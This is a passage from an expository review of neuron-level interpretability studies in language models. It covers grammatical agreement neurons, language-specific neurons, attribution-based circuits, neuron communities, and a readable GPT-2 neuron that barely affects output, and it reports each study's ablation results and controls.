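Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ran these pairs through seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They recorded the absolute activation of every neuron at the last token and ranked the neurons by Welch's t-statistic:

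t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁, s₁² and n₁ are the mean, variance and number of values for acceptable sentences, and m₂, s₂² and n₂ are the same quantities for unacceptable ones. The numerator is a difference in means, as in Probeless, and the denominator corrects for spread, which Probeless does not do. For each phenomenon, the researchers kept the top 1% of neurons, or 675 to 1,310 depending on the model.

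These were hidden-state neurons, so the study doesn't directly test feed-forward ones. In a further analysis of attention and feed-forward block outputs, agreement involved mainly the feed-forward outputs. But these are values after the block's final matrix, where the neurons no longer have separate activation functions.

The contrast also differs from older contrasts, such as the one between singular and plural nouns. A neuron that tracks plural subjects may have the same activation in "the boys greet" and "the boys greets", and would then score zero. The ranking favours neurons that respond to whether the sentence is well formed. A drawback of using absolute values is that a neuron with an activation of 2 on acceptable sentences and −2 on unacceptable ones would also score zero.

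When the researchers split the pairs for a phenomenon in half and ranked the neurons on each half, they selected mostly the same neurons both times. The two lists shared between 63% and 95% of their neurons, compared with about 1% when labels were assigned at random.

Different kinds of agreement also shared neurons. The lists for two phenomena within subject-verb agreement overlapped by 40% on average, and those within determiner-noun agreement ("this book", "these books") by 69%. The overlap was 15% to 23% between different categories of agreement, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other grammatical phenomena.

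Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for these models, but one of their controls weakens this conclusion. They replaced a noun or verb with another word of similar length and frequency, which made the sentence odd but kept it grammatical, and selected neurons for the contrast between the original and altered sentences. These neurons overlapped with the agreement neurons by 13%, nearly as much as some categories of agreement overlapped with each other. Some of the shared neurons may therefore respond to any unexpected word.

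To test whether the models use the selected neurons, the researchers set them to zero and measured how often the model still gave the acceptable sentence a higher probability. The average losses, in percentage points, were:

| Share of neurons set to zero | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 15.2 | 12.7 |

The selected neurons mattered more than random ones, but the difference nearly disappeared at 5%. It also shrank, to 7.9 points against 5.8, when the researchers replaced the activations with one overall average instead of zero. Losses in individual models ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's 7B model to 20.9 in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

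This is evidence for groups of several hundred neurons, some of which are involved in more than one kind of agreement. No neuron in any model was on the list for all 67 phenomena. The researchers ablated all the neurons on each phenomenon's list together, so they didn't test whether the shared neurons matter more than the rest.

Neurons for agreement also overlapped across languages, but less. In Gemma, English and Russian shared 10% of these neurons on average, and English and Chinese shared 2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more neurons for subject-verb agreement.

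### Grammar neurons in bilingual models

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, used the same t-test inside the blocks, on feed-forward neurons and attention units, to study how a model's first language affects its grammar in a second one. They trained small GPT-2 models on English and one of 15 other languages, introducing English either from the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of the 64,000 training steps.

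For each BLiMP category, they selected the top 5% of units in every module. This gave about 3,200 units per model, over 1,800 of them feed-forward neurons. Setting all the selected units to zero lowered BLiMP accuracy by about 3 points, compared with less than 1 point for random units. Since models of this size scored about 77% when trained on English alone, and guessing would score 50%, the models kept most of their grammatical ability. That ability must be spread across many units or have backups outside the selected set.

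When Issam and colleagues instead selected hidden-state neurons at the output of each layer, zeroing them did no more damage than zeroing random ones. This agrees with the 5% row of Kryvosheieva and colleagues' results and suggests that units inside the blocks are better targets for ablation.

The researchers then put a translation into the first language before each English sentence. This raised accuracy more often when the first language had syntax similar to English, and lowered it more often when the syntax was very different. The selected units now came mostly from layers 10 and 11 of the 12-layer network, rather than from the middle layers.

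Attention units contributed measurably to this effect. In models that had started English last, ablating these units did more harm when the translation was present than when it was absent for languages close to English, and this difference declined with syntactic distance (rank correlation −0.73). Feed-forward neurons showed no significant correlation, so a search restricted to them would have missed this pattern. This result is expected from the architecture, because only attention can carry information from the translation to the English sentence.

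### Neurons for particular languages

Comparing whole languages requires only texts in each language, not grammatical annotation. Earlier methods counted a feed-forward neuron as active when its gate value was positive, and looked for neurons active much more often in one language than in the others. These methods miss a neuron whose value is positive in every language but much higher in French, or one whose negative values distinguish English from the other languages.

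*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distributions instead. For languages k and k′, with activations sorted into bins, the overlap is

overlap(k, k′) = Σ min(share of k in the bin, share of k′ in the bin)

If a neuron's activations are 70% low and 30% high for French, but 10% low and 90% high for Spanish, the overlap is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. Overlap ranges from 0 for fully separate distributions to 1 for identical ones. For each neuron, the method splits the languages into two groups so that the highest overlap between any two languages in different groups is as small as possible. It then assigns the neuron to the language or languages in the smaller group. The researchers kept the 1% of neurons with the clearest splits.

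They sampled 100,000 tokens in each of seven languages: English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found 2,972 neurons that each belonged to a single language, about 0.65% of all feed-forward neurons. Two earlier methods selected 4,587 and 1,814. Smaller groups of neurons belonged to more than one language, including 232 shared by Chinese and Japanese and 129 shared by French and Spanish.

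To test the neurons for a language, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its mean over the other languages. On Wikipedia text, this raised prediction error in the target language 4.9 times as much per neuron as it did for neurons found by the first earlier method, and 3.1 times as much as for those found by the second. Replacing the new neurons raised the error by an average of 1.198 in the target language but only 0.006 in the others.

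The method tends to select neurons whose mean activations differ between languages, so the intervention shifts them a long way, and the size of the shift alone might do damage. To test this, the researchers shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. The error rose by only 0.013, both in the target language and in the others. Antverg and Belinkov's comparison of rankings had no such control.

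Chinese was an exception. Changing the neurons for Chinese alone raised the error by only 0.01, but changing the 232 neurons shared with Japanese raised it by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. The two languages share many written characters, so these neurons may track script more than language.

Neurons with negative values turned out to be important for English. The researchers tried to switch the language of generated text by changing neurons for the original and the intended language. The table gives the share of outputs in the intended language, depending on which English neurons they used:

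| English neurons | From English to another language | From another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method (61 neurons) | 1% | 97% |
| Positive on English text (68) | 15% | 96% |
| Negative on English text (top 68) | 76% | 43% |

A method that treats all negative values as inactive misses the neurons in the last row. These neurons affect different parts of the task than the positive ones do, so "English neurons" is too simple a label for either group.

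The evidence points to groups of dozens to hundreds of neurons for each language or pair of languages. It doesn't show that a language depends on any single neuron, or whether the neurons carry vocabulary, spelling or grammar, since the texts differ in all three.

### Circuits that start from the model's output

The studies above choose neurons by label and then test their effect. Arora and colleagues instead looked first for neurons that affect the choice between two verb forms, then asked what those neurons respond to.

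They used four kinds of sentence, with 300 pairs each for the search and 40 for testing. In one kind, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", while its partner, "The secretary near the cars", should continue with "has". The measure m is the model's score for the right form minus its score for the wrong one. To estimate a neuron's contribution, the researchers multiplied the change in its activation between the two sentences by the slope of m:

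contribution = (activation − activation in the partner sentence) · slope of m

They computed the slope in a simplified copy of the model, in which the nonlinear steps have fixed values for the sentence at hand. This takes a single backward pass, compared with ten for the integrated gradients they also tried. The neurons with the largest contributions form the circuit, and the researchers tested it in the original model with two scores:

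faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"Nothing" means that every neuron under study is set to its average activation. If m is 4 in the full model, 0 with nothing, 3.8 with only the circuit and 0.2 without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. Completeness should be close to zero, despite its name.

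About 200 feed-forward neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both, and circuits built from sparse autoencoder units needed about as many. The autoencoders had been somewhat ahead when researchers scored the neurons with integrated gradients, so part of their apparent advantage came from that scoring method. Using feed-forward neurons also avoids the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the model's activations and requires no extra training. The researchers found similar results in two sizes of Gemma 2.

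A neuron that appears at two words is counted twice in the 200, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Even 200 is less than 0.05% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. But the test leaves attention in place, and attention can still carry information from the subject to the verb. The connections are also far less sparse than the neurons. When the researchers pruned connections, they had to keep about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness of over 80%.

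For the sentences with "near the cars", the researchers then read descriptions that a language model had written for the neurons in a larger circuit. At the subject and the preposition, the important neurons were mostly in middle layers and tracked the number of the noun. At "cars", just before the verb, they were in very late layers and tracked the number of the verb. Neuron 4140 in layer 17, for example, is positive on plural nouns in several languages. Its automatic description mentioned only words for "qualities or categories", and the researchers recognized the plural by reading the words themselves.

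For grammatical agreement, Arora and colleagues found evidence for a small group of neurons, but in a test of knowledge they found one neuron that had a large effect on its own. The model answered 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, the researchers could change the top answer from the capital to the state by scaling the activation of neuron 8079 in layer 23.

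### Groups of neurons that recur across texts

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* extends the search to behaviours that nobody has chosen in advance. Its researchers ran ten million passages through Llama 3.1 8B and scored each feed-forward neuron at the final token:

score = |activation · slope of the log-probability of the predicted word|

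They recorded the top five neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict, and divided the network into communities of at most 128 neurons.

They tested the communities on another ten million passages by setting neurons to zero and comparing the model's predictions before (p) and after (q):

divergence = Σ p(w) · log [ p(w) / q(w) ], over all possible next words w

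It is zero when the predictions are identical. A community passes on a passage if it meets three conditions in at least one of its layers:

| Test | Neurons set to zero | Required divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All others in the same layers | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | The community and all others | At least 0.7 |

The last two tests leave intact a few neurons that are important for almost every text. Testing layer necessity guards against a trivial success, since any community would seem sufficient in a layer that doesn't affect the prediction.

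One community of six neurons in six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 passages ending in "an", removing these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four always-important neurons, but removing the other 86,006 neurons in those layers, gave only 0.053. Removing the six as well gave 3.15, which is less than removing the six alone, possibly because the other neurons push the model towards unsuitable words when the six are missing.

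No single neuron in this community was necessary. In a closer test on 100 passages, the researchers kept only the community and the always-important neurons in the six layers. The divergence was 0.06, and it stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 when they removed any one neuron from the community. Removing two particular neurons raised it to 0.65, and removing a third as well raised it to 2.20. A search that ablates one neuron at a time would have missed the whole community. Other communities have less redundancy. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

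Several other communities have grammatical functions. Nine neurons in nine layers help the model choose between "is" and "are" after "there". Another nine neurons detect the plural ending "-s", and without them the model treats the preceding word as singular. A language model sorted over 5,000 communities by function and classed only 2.9% as grammatical, but these accounted for 15.3% of the passages that the classified communities explained. The largest class, at 42.3% of communities, completes common phrases such as "each other".

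At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3% of passages. The share was 8.7% when a community had to pass across at least four layers together, and 3.3% for twelve. Some successes would happen by chance, because the researchers tried many communities and combinations of layers. In a smaller comparison, shuffling neurons between communities reduced the share from 9.9% to 2.9%. Communities built from the neurons with the largest activations did no better than the shuffled ones, at 2.7%.

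These results support the idea that small groups of neurons handle some common behaviours, but they leave open how the model handles the other 90% of passages. Predictions for those passages may depend on widely distributed neurons, or the search may have missed groups that occur rarely, share members or work across several tokens. The researchers looked only at the final token and assigned each neuron to one group at a time.

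### A readable neuron that barely matters

Even a neuron with a clear function may contribute little. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, examined the 3,072 feed-forward neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small and could describe the functions of 27, while the other neurons, about 3,040, had no clear individual functions. One of the 27, neuron 2123, activates strongly on 11.3% of tokens, often word fragments, and reliably indicates when a group of other neurons is active. Setting it to zero changed the model's perplexity by less than 0.1%.

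Activation size was a misleading measure of importance here too. When neuron 2123 was highly active, it and four similar neurons produced 54% of the output by size, but removing all five raised perplexity by only 0.2%. Another ten neurons produced 23% of the output, and removing them raised perplexity by 1.3%.

Balogh also applied Dai and colleagues' method for finding knowledge neurons to 20 facts. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for a fact belonged to the 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance, and many of the same neurons appeared for nearly every fact. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 points, so those neurons can't have been storing the answer. This doesn't refute Dai and colleagues' findings, because they studied BERT and discarded neurons that didn't recur across phrasings of the same fact. It also may not apply to GPT-2's other eleven layers,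 where Balogh found no comparable group of neurons.
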